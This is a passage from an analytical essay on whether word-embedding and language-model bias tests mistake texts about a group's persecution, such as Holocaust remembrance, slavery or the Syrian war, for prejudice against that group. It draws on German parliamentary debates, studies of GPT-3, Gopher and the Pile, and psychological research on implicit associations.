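Evidence from outside parliament also makes the explanation plausible. *Antisemitic Discourse in German-Language Tweets Prior to October 7, 2023* analyses more than 8,000 hand-labelled tweets from 2019 to 2022 that mention *Juden* (Jews) or Israel. Most of the discussion concerned antisemitism, past or present, and little of it was about the everyday lives of Jews and Israelis. If members of parliament talk about Jews similarly, much of what an embedding learns about *Jude* comes from talk of persecution. However, tweets are very different from parliamentary speeches, and "concerned antisemitism" covers both antisemitic tweets and tweets that condemn them.

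The paper doesn't test the explanation. It doesn't report which unpleasant words produced the sentiment score, how many speeches dealt with the Holocaust, or what happens to the score without them. Walter and colleagues mention a qualitative analysis of the anti-communist results, which found moderate left-wingers distancing themselves from communists, but they mention no such analysis for remembrance. Their plot of the words nearest to *Judentum* could have helped, but it ends with the Weimar Republic, before the period in dispute.

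The study also uses history in a way that makes its method hard to prove wrong. It counts agreement with known history as evidence that the method works, but when the sentiment score did not match the expected decline, the team attributed the mismatch to what parliament was discussing. That explanation may well be right.

The timing is also a problem, because if hostility fell after 1945, remembrance had to replace it by about the same amount in every postwar period to keep the score level. But according to König (2005), in *From silence to remembrance*, West German society said nothing about Nazi crimes for twenty years and saw itself only as a victim of the war, and this began to change only in the mid-1960s. The debates on migration are consistent with a country occupied with its own losses. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, the share of sentences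 about migrants has peaks in 1949 and 1953, probably because of debates on expellees and displaced persons.

Based on this history, the sentiment score should have dipped in 1949–1969 and risen later. The frequency of *Jude* roughly followed that pattern, dropping sharply after the war and recovering after 1982, although it stayed below its 1890–1942 levels.

This doesn't refute the explanation, because a few debates can dominate the score of a rare word, and the early Bundestag wasn't entirely silent. Between 1960 and 1979, it debated whether the time limit for prosecuting Nazi murders should expire. These debates, where *Mord* is a legal term as well as a moral one, may have supplied many of the neighbours of *Jude*. The periods are also too long to settle the matter, since 1949–1969 includes both the silence and the start of the change.

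### Rival explanations

Persistent hostility is one possible explanation for the sentiment score staying high. Antisemitism didn't vanish in 1945, and former members of the Nazi party sat in the early Bundestag. If their attitudes kept the score up, it should be highest in 1949–1969 and fall as they left. The stereotype views should also have stayed high, which is hard to reconcile with the falling average. A shift from the old stereotypes to vaguer expressions of dislike is unlikely to explain the difference, because anyone careful enough to avoid "usury" would presumably avoid "filth" as well, and the sentiment list contains few vaguer words.

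**Reports of war.** Walter and colleagues removed *Kreuz* (cross) from the Christian words because it also appears in the name of the Iron Cross, a military decoration. They kept "Israel" and "Israelis" among the Jewish words, although Israel became a state in 1948 and the Bundestag has often discussed its wars. Such debates put "Israel" near the words for attack, death and killing, which would raise the sentiment score whether speakers sympathized with Israel, criticized it or did neither. If so, the effect should be small before the Six-Day War of 1967 and larger from then on, with the war of 1973, the Lebanon war of 1982, the two Palestinian uprisings and the later wars in Gaza.

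The direct effect of two words is limited, because WEAT weights every target word equally. If both words' association scores fell by 0.10, the average of the 15 Jewish words would fall by only 0.013. The two words could also have an indirect effect, since "Jewish" and "Zionist" share many neighbours with "Israel".

The same arithmetic counts against remembrance as an explanation. Memorial speeches probably mention Jews, Jewish people, Judaism and synagogues, and rarely the Talmud, Moses or kosher food. If the scores of the first four each fell by 0.10, the average would fall by 0.027. That is twice the direct effect of "Israel" and "Israelis", but most of the words on the list would be unaffected.

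With so few target words, a handful of odd vectors can move the result. "Orthodox" can describe a Greek church or a Marxist, and "Abraham" can be a member's surname. The list also changes between periods, because the program drops any word used fewer than five times. "Israelis" is very unlikely to have had a vector in 1890, and *mosaisch* may have lost its vector by 2010. This noise should cause irregular jumps, especially in 1949–1982, when *Jude* was rare. It shouldn't produce a level line, but it could hide a moderate rise or fall. The paper's text gives no margin of error for the sentiment score, so it's unclear how steady the score was.

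Walter and colleagues warn that the mix of parties may decisively affect their results. The number of parties with active speakers ranged from two in the Nazi period to ten in 1890–1918. The Nazi party was gone after 1945, and West Germany banned the Communist party in 1956. If these changes drove the results, hostility should fall sharply in all seven views between the Weimar Republic and 1949–1969. The changes can help explain why the average fell, but not why the sentiment score didn't.

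The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) entered parliament in 2017, so it could affect only the end of the last period, which starts in 2005. *The populist radical right as memory entrepreneur?* covers debates from 2017 to 2021. According to its figures, the AfD produced about 14% of all words but about 22% of those counted under terms linked to the memory of Nazism. Most other parties used more positive words around such terms than the AfD did, perhaps because they were praising the democracy that followed. Such praise would lower the sentiment score, which complicates the remembrance explanation.

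The explanations make different predictions for the sentiment score after the war:

| Explanation | 1949–1969 | 1969–1982 | 1982–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembrance | Low, unless a few debates on Nazi crimes dominate | Rising | Highest |
| Persistent hostility | Highest | Falling | Lowest |
| Reports of war | Low until 1967 | Higher | High |
| Too few words | Irregular | Irregular | Somewhat steadier |
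| Changing parties | Well below Weimar | Little change | Little change until 2017 |

None of these alone would produce a level line, but a mixture could, for example if hostility declined while remembrance and reports of war increased. Remembrance probably contributed, at least from the 1980s on, but the published results don't show how much. The only postwar rise that Walter and colleagues report is a slight increase in the average in 1982–1998, when *Jude* was becoming more frequent again. Those years also brought the Lebanon war, the first Palestinian uprising and Iraqi missile attacks on Israel, so remembrance or reports of war could explain the rise, and the paper doesn't identify which of the seven views produced it.

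## Where else has the same problem been seen?

Black people, Syrians and LGBTQ people have all had low scores in tests on news articles, web text or language models, and texts often mention each group in connection with violence or oppression. White people have scored low too, possibly because some of the same texts name them as the wrongdoers. None of these studies demonstrated the confound, which would require removing the text about such wrongs and finding that the group's score improves. In some studies the researchers suggested the confound as an explanation, and in others the results are only compatible with it.

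### News reports of a murder

The best evidence ties a change in the score to a particular event. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that the words nearest to "gay" in the *New York Times* became more unpleasant in 1999, after the murder of Matthew Shepard. A surge of hostility among the newspaper's writers is a less likely cause, because their descriptions of LGBTQ people became more humanizing overall during the three decades studied.

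Mendelsohn and colleagues didn't correct for the coverage of Shepard's murder. Retraining the 1999 embedding without those articles would have shown how far they moved the score. Without that test, the confound is well supported as an explanation for the 1999 score but hasn't been demonstrated.

### The text that language models learn from

In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) looked for similar patterns in more than 800 gigabytes of English text, which the research group EleutherAI assembled from 22 sources to train language models. They searched for words that appear in the same sentence as a group's name. For race, they used phrases such as "black man" and "white woman", because "black" and "white" often don't refer to race. They then ranked adjectives and adverbs by how strongly each is associated with a particular group, giving extra weight to common words.

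Such a ranking can pick up the subject of a conversation instead of a description of the group. For example, "religious" ranks high for "atheist". Gao and colleagues point out that this probably reflects the kind of conversation in which people use the word "atheist", since few writers would call an atheist religious.

"Unarmed" and "civil" are among the words most strongly tied to Black people. They most likely come from reports of police shooting unarmed Black men and from texts about civil rights. Neither word is an insult, and writers who put "unarmed" in front of "black man" are usually objecting to what happened to him. But "scary" and "criminal" are also among these words, and they are much harder to attribute to sympathetic writing.

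Gao and colleagues also averaged the sentiment of the accompanying words, using SentiWordNet, a dictionary that rates words as positive or negative:

| Group | Average sentiment |
|---|---|
| Hispanic | −0.024 |
| Asian | −0.028 |
| White | −0.114 |
| Black | −0.148 |

The score for White people is much closer to the one for Black people than to the other two. Text about racism could produce this pattern, because it tends to name both groups, one as the victims and the other as the perpetrators. Crime reports could also produce it. Gao and colleagues suggest them as the reason all four scores are negative, since news articles often describe a suspect as, say, an "asian man". They don't discuss why Black people score lowest, so that result is compatible with the confound but doesn't establish it.

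Among the religious terms, "Jew" had the lowest sentiment and "Buddhist" the highest. Gao and colleagues think this may be because people have long used "Jew" as an insult. The words associated with it include "demonic", "false" and "stupid", which gives this explanation some support. They also include "german", which could come from texts about the Holocaust or about Jewish life in Germany at other times. The comparison is also uneven, because "Jew" is normally a noun for a person, while "Buddhist" and "Hindu" also appear in phrases about temples and festivals. Texts remembering the Holocaust may have lowered the score for "Jew", but these results don't show that they did.

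The scores also depend on how researchers measure sentiment. In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) scored whole sentences that name a group, in nine collections of text including the Pile. Most groups came out neutral or slightly positive, whereas Gao and colleagues had found negative scores for every racial group. Elazar and colleagues think the difference is probably because Gao and colleagues scored only the words that most often accompany a group's name. Sentences about Black people were still more negative than the others in all nine collections.

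Black people therefore still rank low when the method changes, even though most scores change sign. Scoring whole sentences doesn't show why, because a sentence that mourns a murder is negative as a whole, so the confound remains. The word "black" may also lower the scores. Elazar and colleagues used a tool that looks words up in a sentiment dictionary, which may rate "black" as negative because it can mean "gloomy". They describe no step that excludes the group's name from the calculation. If the name was included and rated negative, it would have lowered the scores of sentences about Black people whatever they were about.

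### What GPT-3 wrote about race

OpenAI warned about the confound when it tested GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The researchers gave the model prompts such as "The Black man was very" and "People would describe the Asian person as", and collected 800 continuations of each. They picked out the words that occurred disproportionately often with each race and looked up each word's sentiment, again in SentiWordNet. On their scale, "wonderfulness" scores 100, "chalet" 0 and "wretched" −87.5.

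Across seven models of different sizes, "Black" had the lowest sentiment in five and "Asian" had the highest in three. The differences between races were slightly smaller in the larger models.

The researchers cautioned that such scores can reflect social history. They gave the example that text about slavery is often negative, so a group it mentions may get a negative score. They also noted that their prompts pushed the model to talk about race, and that the results don't show what it writes about people when nobody raises the subject.

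Using only the words that are disproportionately common in texts about a group probably makes the confound worse. Suppose 40 of the 800 texts about one group mention slavery, and the other 760 use the same everyday vocabulary as the texts about all the other groups. The everyday words are excluded because they occur equally often with every group, so the group's score depends on the vocabulary of the 40 texts that mention slavery, which are only 5% of the total.

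It's unclear whether discussions of slavery lowered the score for "Black", because OpenAI didn't publish the words responsible. A prompt that ends in "was very" is normally followed by an adjective, so any discussion of slavery would have to come later in the continuation. A model that often produced "angry" or "violent" would lower the score without mentioning slavery. The slavery explanation is therefore only the researchers' suggestion, which they could have checked by reading a few hundred of the continuations.

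OpenAI published the most characteristic words for each religion, but without sentiment scores. The ten for Judaism include "Racists", which could come from sentences about racists who hate Jews or from sentences that accuse Jews of racism. The ten for Islam include "Terrorism", and the source texts may describe Muslims as the attackers or the victims. A sentiment dictionary rates each word the same in either case.

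### Victims and wrongdoers in Gopher's texts

DeepMind ran a similar test in 2021 on Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter language model. Researchers had the model continue prompts such as "The Jewish person could" 100 times each, and a sentiment classifier rated the continuations from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). They left the prompt out of the rated text in case the classifier reacted to the group's name.

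One of DeepMind's comparisons covered ten countries, among them Syria, Iraq, Denmark and Finland. Gopher's texts about Syria often used words such as "flee" and "escape", which describe what millions of Syrians had done during the civil war. DeepMind's researchers warned that forcing a model to use equal sentiment for all countries might erase historical and political context. This is better evidence than OpenAI's remark about slavery, because the words come from the model's own texts and clearly concern harm to the group. But DeepMind didn't measure how much these words lowered Syria's score, so the confound is again only a suggestion.

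The fairness measure that DeepMind used would still count this difference as bias. It compares the scores for each country with the scores for all countries together:

$$\text{bias}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}W_1(P_g,P_{\text{all}})$$

Here $G$ is the set of countries, $P_g$ is the distribution of scores for country $g$, and $P_{\text{all}}$ is the distribution for all countries. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the scores in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other.

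Suppose that every text about Syria scores 0.3 and every text about the other nine countries scores 0.6. To match the overall distribution, 90% of Syria's scores would have to move up by 0.3, so its distance is 0.27. For each of the other countries, 10% of the scores would have to move down by 0.3, which gives a distance of 0.03. The ten distances average 0.054, and Syria accounts for half of that. The measure reaches zero only if the model writes about Syria in the same mix of tones as about Denmark.

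Gopher's results for race include the reverse problem, where text about wrongdoing can lower the score of the wrongdoer's group. Texts about White people had low sentiment scores, and "racist" and "racism" were among the words associated with "White". These words describe wrongdoing, so the low score may partly reflect criticism of racism by White people. A report on a racist killing may name a Black victim and a White killer, and its negative tone can lower the scores of both groups. Someone who looked only at the scores might conclude that the model is biased against both.

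DeepMind's researchers took the word lists as a sign that the model had absorbed past and present ways of talking about particular groups. They didn't test whether "racist" and "racism" caused the low score, so that explanation is untested in the mirror case, as it is in the Syrian one.

Other models have shown the same pairing. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, point to tests from 2022 in which texts about Black and White people had the lowest sentiment of all groups. This was true both of the original models and of versions with further training to make them helpful and harmless. (They also cite GPT-3 as scoring lower for White people than for Black people, but OpenAI reported that "Black" was lowest in five of its seven models.)

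### Naming a group that usually goes unnamed

Another possible cause of the low scores for White people is that writers seldom mention that someone is White. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, the published version of the same study, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) inserted the names of six racial groups into ready-made sentences and had models label each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. One sentence reads "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics". The sentence is neutral whichever race it names, so if a model labels the White version negative more often than the others, the word "White" must be responsible.

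The study's measure is a gap in error rates:

$$d(X)=\mathrm{FPR}(X)-\overline{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

For negative labels, $\mathrm{FPR}(X)$ is the share of positive and neutral sentences about group $X$ that the model wrongly calls negative, and $\overline{\mathrm{FPR}}$ is the average across groups. If a model mislabels 20% of these sentences about White people and the average is 12%, the gap is 0.08. The researchers calculated a second gap for sentences that a model wrongly calls positive.

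Models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families were trained to classify sentiment and tested on three sets of sentences. On a set with equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative sentences, most models wrongly labeled text about White people negative more often than average, and all of them wrongly labeled it positive less often than average. On a set of neutral job descriptions, many models labeled text about White people negative about as often as average, but every model still labeled it positive less often.

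Text about African Americans often showed a similar shift. The pattern also mostly held when the researchers asked models for the sentiment without the extra training, in a test that included Gemma and Qwen models. These models are small and old by late-2026 standards, and the size of the effect varied a lot even among them. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of wrongly negative labels averaged 21 percentage points for Llama-2-13B and 2 for the newer Llama-3-8B.

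The researchers suspect that the apparent bias against White people comes from markedness, the linguists' term for mentioning a trait mainly when it departs from an assumed default. American writers tend to write "a Black president" but just "a president" if the president is White. A phrase like "a White cartoonist" is therefore unusual, and a model may misjudge a sentence that contains it. Kohankhaki and colleagues support this explanation with similar shifts they found for "heterosexual" and, somewhat less consistently, for male terms, which also name assumed defaults. They present markedness as a conjecture, because a proper test would require training a large model from scratch on text that names all groups consistently.

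Rarity alone doesn't explain why the errors lean negative. If an unusual phrase merely confused the models, we would expect more mistakes in both directions, but wrongly positive labels became less common. Part of the reason may be the contexts in which writers do say "White". They need the word to explain segregation and racist violence, and white supremacists use it often. Both kinds of text would surround "White" with unpleasant words. The study shows that the word shifts the labels but doesn't test this explanation, so its results are consistent with the mirror version of the confound without establishing it.

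The same habit affects the names of minorities. A reporter writing about a dentist's retirement has little reason to mention that the dentist is Jewish, while one writing about an attack on a synagogue can hardly avoid the word. Suppose a newspaper prints 900 everyday articles about Jewish people and 100 about antisemitism. If 5% of the everyday articles and all of the antisemitism articles use the word "Jewish", it appears in 45 + 100 = 145 articles. About 69% of those are about antisemitism, compared with 10% of the full coverage. An embedding program learns the vector for "Jewish" only from text that contains the word, so most of the everyday articles would not affect it.

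The study of German tweets found a similar imbalance: antisemitism was the dominant topic in the discussion of *Juden* and Israel. An embedding trained on these tweets would probably place *Juden* near words for hatred and violence, whatever the writers thought of Jews. But the study didn't train an embedding or calculate an association score, so it shows that the conditions for the confound existed on German Twitter, not that they affected any scores.

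### Tests of whether a model has become less biased

The confound could also mislead people who try to remove bias from language models. One test they have used to judge their methods is the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which adapts WEAT to models that process whole sentences. It inserts the target and attribute words into plain sentences such as "This is a church" and compares the vectors of those sentences. A version for religious groups, SEAT-Religion-2b, uses the same list of unpleasant words as WEAT.

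A method for removing bias can therefore improve a model's score by weakening the link between a group and murder. In the earlier worked example, if a debiasing method lowered the Jewish term's cosine with "murder" from 0.45 to the Christian term's 0.10, the measured gap between the groups would halve, from 0.175 to 0.0875, even though no insults had been removed. The model might also have lost some of what it had learned about the Holocaust. A method that removed only insults would not improve the score in this example, because "filth" and "stink" contributed nothing to the gap.

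An overall SEAT score doesn't show which words produced an improvement, so the use of the list shows that this could happen with real methods, but not whether it has.

Recent work hasn't removed that risk. RPAM, which tests models that generate text, keeps the original word lists, so it also counts "murder" against a group whose members were the victims. Kohankhaki and colleagues address misleading sentiment scores, but focus on those caused by the unusual naming of groups. One remedy they propose is to compare sentences about "a CEO" with sentences about "a White CEO". This could show how much the added word changes a model's answer, but not whether the word got its negative associations from hostile texts or from texts about past wrongs.

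## Is a link between a group and suffering a form of prejudice?

Psychologists have argued since 2004 about whether an IAT score still shows prejudice if it comes from knowing that a group has suffered. They disagree about whether linking a group with oppression makes people think worse of it, and about what the word "prejudice" should cover. Experiments on the first question have pointed in opposite directions. People's IAT scores for a group became more negative when they saw its name next to words such as "victimized", but mostly became more positive when they read about how another group had wronged it. Embeddings are trained on something much more like the word pairs than the stories.

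### The 2004 exchange

Hal Arkes and Philip Tetlock opened the dispute by comparing Jesse Jackson, the Black civil rights leader, with Jesse Helms, a senator who had opposed civil rights laws. Both might be quick to pair Black faces with unpleasant words, and so get the same IAT score, but Helms might do so out of hostility and Jackson because the words call up what Black Americans have been through.

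After several psychologists had responded, Tetlock and Arkes (2004) restated their alternative explanations for a negative score in *The Implicit Prejudice Exchange*. The score may reflect a stereotype that a person knows but rejects, feelings such as shame and guilt, or awareness of facts about a group, including a history of slavery. They used the psychologist Gordon Allport's 1954 definition of prejudice, "an antipathy based on a faulty and inflexible generalization". The link between "Jews" and "murder" in a memorial speech doesn't fit this definition, since the speaker feels no antipathy and the murders happened.

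Banaji, Nosek and Greenwald (2004), in *No Place for Nostalgia in Science*, replied that psychology had moved on from Allport. In their view, people can have attitudes they don't endorse, much as they can have memories they can't consciously recall. They also argued that prejudice doesn't require antipathy, and pointed to research on benevolent sexism, a warm attitude towards women that treats them as less capable than men and in need of men's protection. Such an attitude can hold women back without any hostility, so looking only for hostility would miss the harm.

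They also rejected the idea that a score might reflect the culture rather than the person. Children in South India learn from the people around them to love very hot pickles, but we still regard the taste as the child's own. They denied that the IAT measures "mere association", citing a review of 86 samples in which implicit measures predicted discrimination between social groups better than stated attitudes did.

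That last claim remains disputed. In *Strong Claims and Weak Evidence*, Blanton, Jaccard, Tetlock and colleagues reanalysed two influential studies that others had used to show that the IAT predicts discrimination. Jost (2019), in *The IAT Is Dead, Long Live the IAT*, denies that such critiques are damning or that researchers have ignored them.

None of these replies directly addresses the person whose negative associations come from sympathy. If that person also treats Black people worse, there is a good case for counting the associations as a kind of prejudice. Tetlock and Arkes partly concede this, because they would accept unequal treatment of equally qualified people in jobs, housing or university admissions as evidence against their position. If the person treats everyone alike, it is much harder to see what calling the associations prejudice would add.

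But more data won't settle what "prejudice" should mean. Tetlock and Arkes argue that prejudice is "a value as well as a factual judgment", so an experiment can show that people have a negative association but not that they deserve blame for it. The two sides were closer on this than they sounded. Visitors to the public IAT website could already read that many people with an automatic preference for White faces are not prejudiced, if prejudice means endorsing negative attitudes.

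Part of this argument doesn't apply to a body of text. It makes little sense to ask whether a score for 20 years of parliamentary debates belongs to the culture or to a person, because the debates are a piece of the culture and contain many people's words. The point about sympathy is stronger for text, because static embeddings retain little information about who did what to whom, whereas Jackson knows who enslaved whom.

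### Word pairs

Uhlmann, Brescoll and Paluck (2006), in *Are members of low status groups perceived as bad, or badly off?*, tested whether associating a group with oppression can produce a negative IAT score. They used the term "egalitarian negative associations" for links between a group and being wronged, which are unpleasant but not hostile to the group.

In their first study, 72 people took tests of how readily they linked African Americans with oppression and with "bad". People who made one link more readily tended to make the other more readily too. The two scores correlated at 0.30, which means they share about 9% of their variation. The correlation doesn't show what caused what. Somebody who dislikes a group may be quicker to link it with anything unpleasant, including oppression.

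To deal with that problem, the researchers invented a group for the next two studies, the Noffians, about whom nobody could have an opinion yet. They used classical conditioning, repeatedly showing the name together with words such as "oppressed", "maltreated" and "victimized". Afterwards, people's IAT scores for the Noffians were more negative. In the third study, the average difference in reaction time was 135 milliseconds after the pairings with oppression and 10 milliseconds in the comparison condition. People's stated opinions of the Noffians did not change.

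For comparison, students in the original IAT study showed an average effect of 167 milliseconds for flowers and insects. The procedures differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but the effect for the fictional group was clearly not trivial. A few words about mistreatment had produced a score that researchers would ordinarily interpret as considerable prejudice against that group.

Uhlmann and colleagues warned that egalitarian negative associations may still contribute to prejudiced behaviour. The wish to believe that the world is fair could be one reason. In some experiments, people have thought less of a victim of undeserved suffering, presumably because it is uncomfortable to believe that such things happen to people who did nothing wrong. Uhlmann and colleagues proposed measuring a group's link with oppression separately and controlling for it statistically, to see what remains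 of the ordinary score.

Psychologists have since tried this with 891 Americans. Each person took the usual Black–White IAT and a second one that paired Black and White faces with words like "oppressed" and "mistreated" or "privileged" and "powerful". They also answered questions about their racial attitudes. If the link with oppression adds to the IAT score but goes with less prejudice, it should hide part of the relation between the two. Statisticians call this suppression. With $r$ for a correlation, $X$ for the IAT score, $O$ for the oppression score and $Y$ for stated prejudice, the relation between $X$ and $Y$ after controlling for $O$ is

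$$\beta=\frac{r_{XY}-r_{XO}\,r_{OY}}{1-r_{XO}^2}$$

Suppose that the IAT score correlates at 0.30 with both stated prejudice and the oppression score, and that the oppression score correlates at −0.20 with stated prejudice. Then $\beta$ is (0.30 + 0.06) / 0.91, or about 0.40, so controlling for the oppression score strengthens the relation between the IAT score and stated prejudice, which was 0.30 without the control.

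The real data showed the same pattern. The researchers also estimated the IAT score of a person who reported no prejudice, on a scale where zero means no preference. In the larger of two samples, with 626 people, this estimate fell from 0.22 to 0.10 when they also assumed that the person had no association with oppression or privilege. Controlling for a test of positive and negative pictures made almost no difference, so the drop doesn't just reflect how fast people are at such tasks.

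About half of that apparent prejudice was therefore associated with the link to oppression, which gives some support to both critics and defenders of the IAT. The main weakness of the analysis is that the researchers checked their corrected scores mostly against what people said about their own attitudes, and psychologists developed the IAT partly because they didn't trust such answers. The analysis also can't rule out that the link to oppression has bad effects of its own that people don't report.

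### When the same score has opposite meanings

Andreychik and Gill (2012), in *Do negative implicit associations imply negative attitudes?*, used people's explanations of a group's situation to distinguish hostile associations from sympathetic ones. Some people attribute the position of African Americans to external causes, meaning causes outside the group itself, and others reject such explanations. More negative associations went with more negative stated attitudes among people who rejected external explanations, but with more positive stated attitudes among those who accepted them.

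In a second study, an experiment, giving people external explanations led them to form negative associations, which predicted compassionate responses. In the remaining two studies, people who favoured external explanations had more negative associations if they were more prone to empathy, and their negative IAT scores correlated with automatic thoughts related to empathy. Lee et al. found something similar for emotions across three studies. When people understood their negative feelings towards Black Americans as sympathy rather than fear, those feelings were less strongly related to fear of Black Americans. These people also showed less racial bias on a physiological measure.

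If this is right, subtracting the same amount from everybody's score won't correct the problem, because a high score is a bad sign in some people and a good sign in others. The same should be true of texts. One newspaper may attribute a group's poverty to laziness and another to laws that kept the group out of schools and jobs. Both put the group's name near "poverty", which is on the standard list of unpleasant words. The newspapers differ in their explanations, which affect a WEAT score only through whatever other words are on the lists.

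### Stories of oppression

Uhlmann and colleagues' results raised the possibility that teachers and museums might strengthen people's automatic prejudices by telling them about past oppression. Kurdi, Krosch and Ferguson (2023) tested this in *Oppressed Groups Engender Implicit Positivity*, which reports seven studies with 5,323 volunteers. They used historical narratives of about 450 to 550 words instead of Uhlmann and colleagues' word pairs.

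The first narrative described an invented people who invaded their neighbours on a false pretext, burned settlements and killed 83,000 people, some after they had surrendered. A third people lived behind a mountain range and knew nothing about the invasion. The second narrative was an accurate account of the Armenian genocide with invented names for the Turks, the Armenians and a group of bystanders. A third study used the same account with the real names, and the bystanders were the Portuguese. Of two further narratives, one described how White Americans mistreated the Illiniwek, a Native American people, and the other described the history of slavery in the United States.

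The table gives the IAT results in standard deviations, and positive numbers are in the victims' favour. For studies with a control group, the numbers measure how far the narrative moved people's scores. For the other two, they measure the preference itself.

| Participants | Narrative | Victims compared with perpetrators | Victims compared with bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 914 Americans | Invented war | 0.32 | 0.18 |
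| 1,209 Americans | Armenian genocide, invented names | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 802 Americans | Armenian genocide, real names | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 494 White Americans | Mistreatment of Native Americans | 0.19 | Not tested |
| 693 White Americans | US slavery | 0.05 | Not tested |
| 524 people outside the US | US slavery, invented names | 0.25 | Not tested |
| 687 Black Americans | US slavery | 0.08 | Not tested |

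The last column matters most because it compares the victims with uninvolved bystanders, whereas a preference for victims over perpetrators might only reflect dislike of the perpetrators. People still preferred the victims to the bystanders, although the evidence is somewhat weak in the second study, where the margin of error just includes zero. There was no bystander group for Native Americans, so part of that shift may be a lower opinion of White Americans.

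The effects of 0.05 and 0.08 are too small to distinguish from zero. Kurdi and colleagues think that Americans had already absorbed the history of slavery, particularly after the protests of 2020, so a short summary added nothing. They contrast this with the history of Native Americans, whom the public hears little about. The narrative did work on people outside the United States when it used invented names, which suggests that the text wasn't the problem. But Kurdi and colleagues also note that White Americans know a limited amount of Black history, and that a less basic account might have had an effect.

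(One detail from the second study is relevant to the German debates. Of 457 people who read about the Armenian genocide under invented names, 67% guessed that the victims were Jews or that the perpetrators were Germans or Nazis. Some may have been expressing what they already felt about the Holocaust.)

The volunteers came from an educational website about the IAT and took the test shortly after reading. Kurdi and colleagues don't know how long the effect lasts. But they did not find in any of the seven studies that a narrative of oppression made people think worse of the victims.

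### Why pairs and stories differ

The most likely reason is that readers learn from a story who was to blame. They learn that one group attacked, that the other had done nothing to provoke it, and often that the rest of the world was horrified. Pairing "Noffians" with "victimized" implies that somebody wronged the Noffians, but not who did it or why. A person who sees only the pairing may remember little more than that Noffians are associated with something bad.

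Kurdi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that shows both influences. Researchers paired made-up words such as "lokanta" with real ones such as "happy". People's automatic response to "lokanta" became positive when the researchers described the two words as equivalent. Describing them as opposites weakened this effect. Knowing how the words were related therefore changed people's automatic response. In most earlier studies of this kind, such knowledge had only reduced the effect of an unpleasant pairing. The narratives reversed it, perhaps because they gave readers much more to reason about.

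This explanation is plausible but not fully tested. Kurdi and colleagues did not include a condition with bare word pairs, so we can't compare the two methods on the same people and group. The first narrative also called the victims "peaceable" and prosperous, which would have made them more likeable regardless of the massacre. The later narratives left out such descriptions and still produced positive shifts.

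The difference matters for embeddings because an embedding program is in roughly the same position as the people who learned about the Noffians. Training on many accounts of the Armenian genocide would move both "Armenians" and "Turks" towards the unpleasant words, whereas people who read such an account moved the two groups apart.

The same speech can therefore make its listeners think better of a group and give the group a worse WEAT score. This is a problem for anyone who uses WEAT scores to estimate the attitudes people would pick up from a text. The estimate may be reasonable for texts that call a group dirty or dishonest, where the word pairs and the message are both negative, but it may have the wrong sign for remembrance text.

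Repetition could widen the gap between people and embeddings. If Kurdi and colleagues are right about slavery, people who already know a history stop reacting to summaries of it. But an embedding's link between "Jews" and "murder" can keep getting stronger as more memorial speeches are added to its training text.

Newer language models process whole sentences and can explain who wronged whom, so they might behave more like the readers of stories, but how much this helps a bias test depends on the test. A method that scores single words after a group's name, as RPAM does, may still pick up the link between the group and suffering, even if the model could explain the genocide well.

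### Groups that appear almost only as victims

Sympathetic writing can arguably do harm, at least when a body of text contains hardly anything else about a group. Suppose someone has never met a Jewish person and nearly every text they read about Jews concerns persecution. Even if none of these texts is hostile, the reader learns little about Jewish neighbours, colleagues, jokes or holidays, and may come to think of Jews mainly as people to whom terrible things happen.

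The German tweets about Jews and Israel fit this description fairly well, and so do Gopher's texts about Syria. A writing assistant that makes every Syrian character a refugee gives users a narrow idea of Syrians, even if each story portrays them kindly.

Research on sexism suggests that goodwill toward a group may not rule out prejudice against it. Mattan and Cloutier note in *A registered report on how implicit pro-rich bias is shaped by the perceiver's gender and socioeconomic status* (2020) that benevolent sexism can hamper women's advancement because it implies that they are less competent. Pity for victims may work similarly. People might like a group better for having suffered and still not consider its members when choosing a surgeon or a mayor. Kurdi and colleagues' IAT would not detect this because it measured whether people linked a group with good or bad, not with competence or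 helplessness.

People who care about a group can still hold an unflattering picture of it. PsyPost's *Egalitarians and anti-egalitarians share the same negative mental image of the poor* reports on research that reconstructed the faces people pictured when they thought of a poor person. Other people rated the faces from egalitarians as just as lazy-looking as those from people who favour inequality. An older theory of prejudice, which Gregg, Seibt and Banaji (2006) summarize, offers one explanation. In this theory, links that the media repeat often enough become automatic for everyone in a culture, including those who reject them on principle.

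The evidence on the other side is at least as direct. Chudy (2018) finds that White Americans' support for policies that benefit Black people would be far lower without racial sympathy, meaning distress over Black people's suffering. Kurdi and colleagues found that narratives of oppression shifted automatic responses in the victims' favour. A single narrative of 500 words is very different from a lifetime of coverage, so these results don't refute the argument about one-sided portrayal, but they do show that we can't assume such portrayal is harmful. Coverage of suffering may also win a group support and narrow people's idea of it at the same time.

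### Whether to call it bias

The argument for calling this "bias" is that the texts treat groups differently and the difference may have effects. Someone who reads about Christians at weddings and Jews at memorials gets an unequal picture of the two groups, whatever the writers intended. Banaji and colleagues' argument about benevolent prejudice applies almost unchanged, since waiting for evidence of hostility would mean ignoring any harm that well-meaning people do.

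One objection to the broad definition is that "bias" sounds like an accusation, and it would be applied to people who commemorate the victims. Tetlock and Arkes make this objection about individuals, who feel censured when researchers call them prejudiced. Under the broad definition, a parliament that holds a memorial debate each January would look worse than one that never mentions the subject. The definition also gives the same name to hostile text, which should be reduced, and one-sided portrayal, which is corrected by adding text about other aspects of the group.

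The choice of remedy matters a great deal. In the earlier example of a newspaper, the word "Jewish" appeared in 145 articles, 100 about antisemitism and 45 about everyday matters. Suppose an editor wants articles on antisemitism to make up only 10% of these articles. The editor could name the group in another 855 everyday articles, making the share 100 of 1,000, or delete 95 of the articles on antisemitism, making it 5 of 50. Deleting takes much less work, but it removes nearly everything the newspaper had printed about hatred of Jews.

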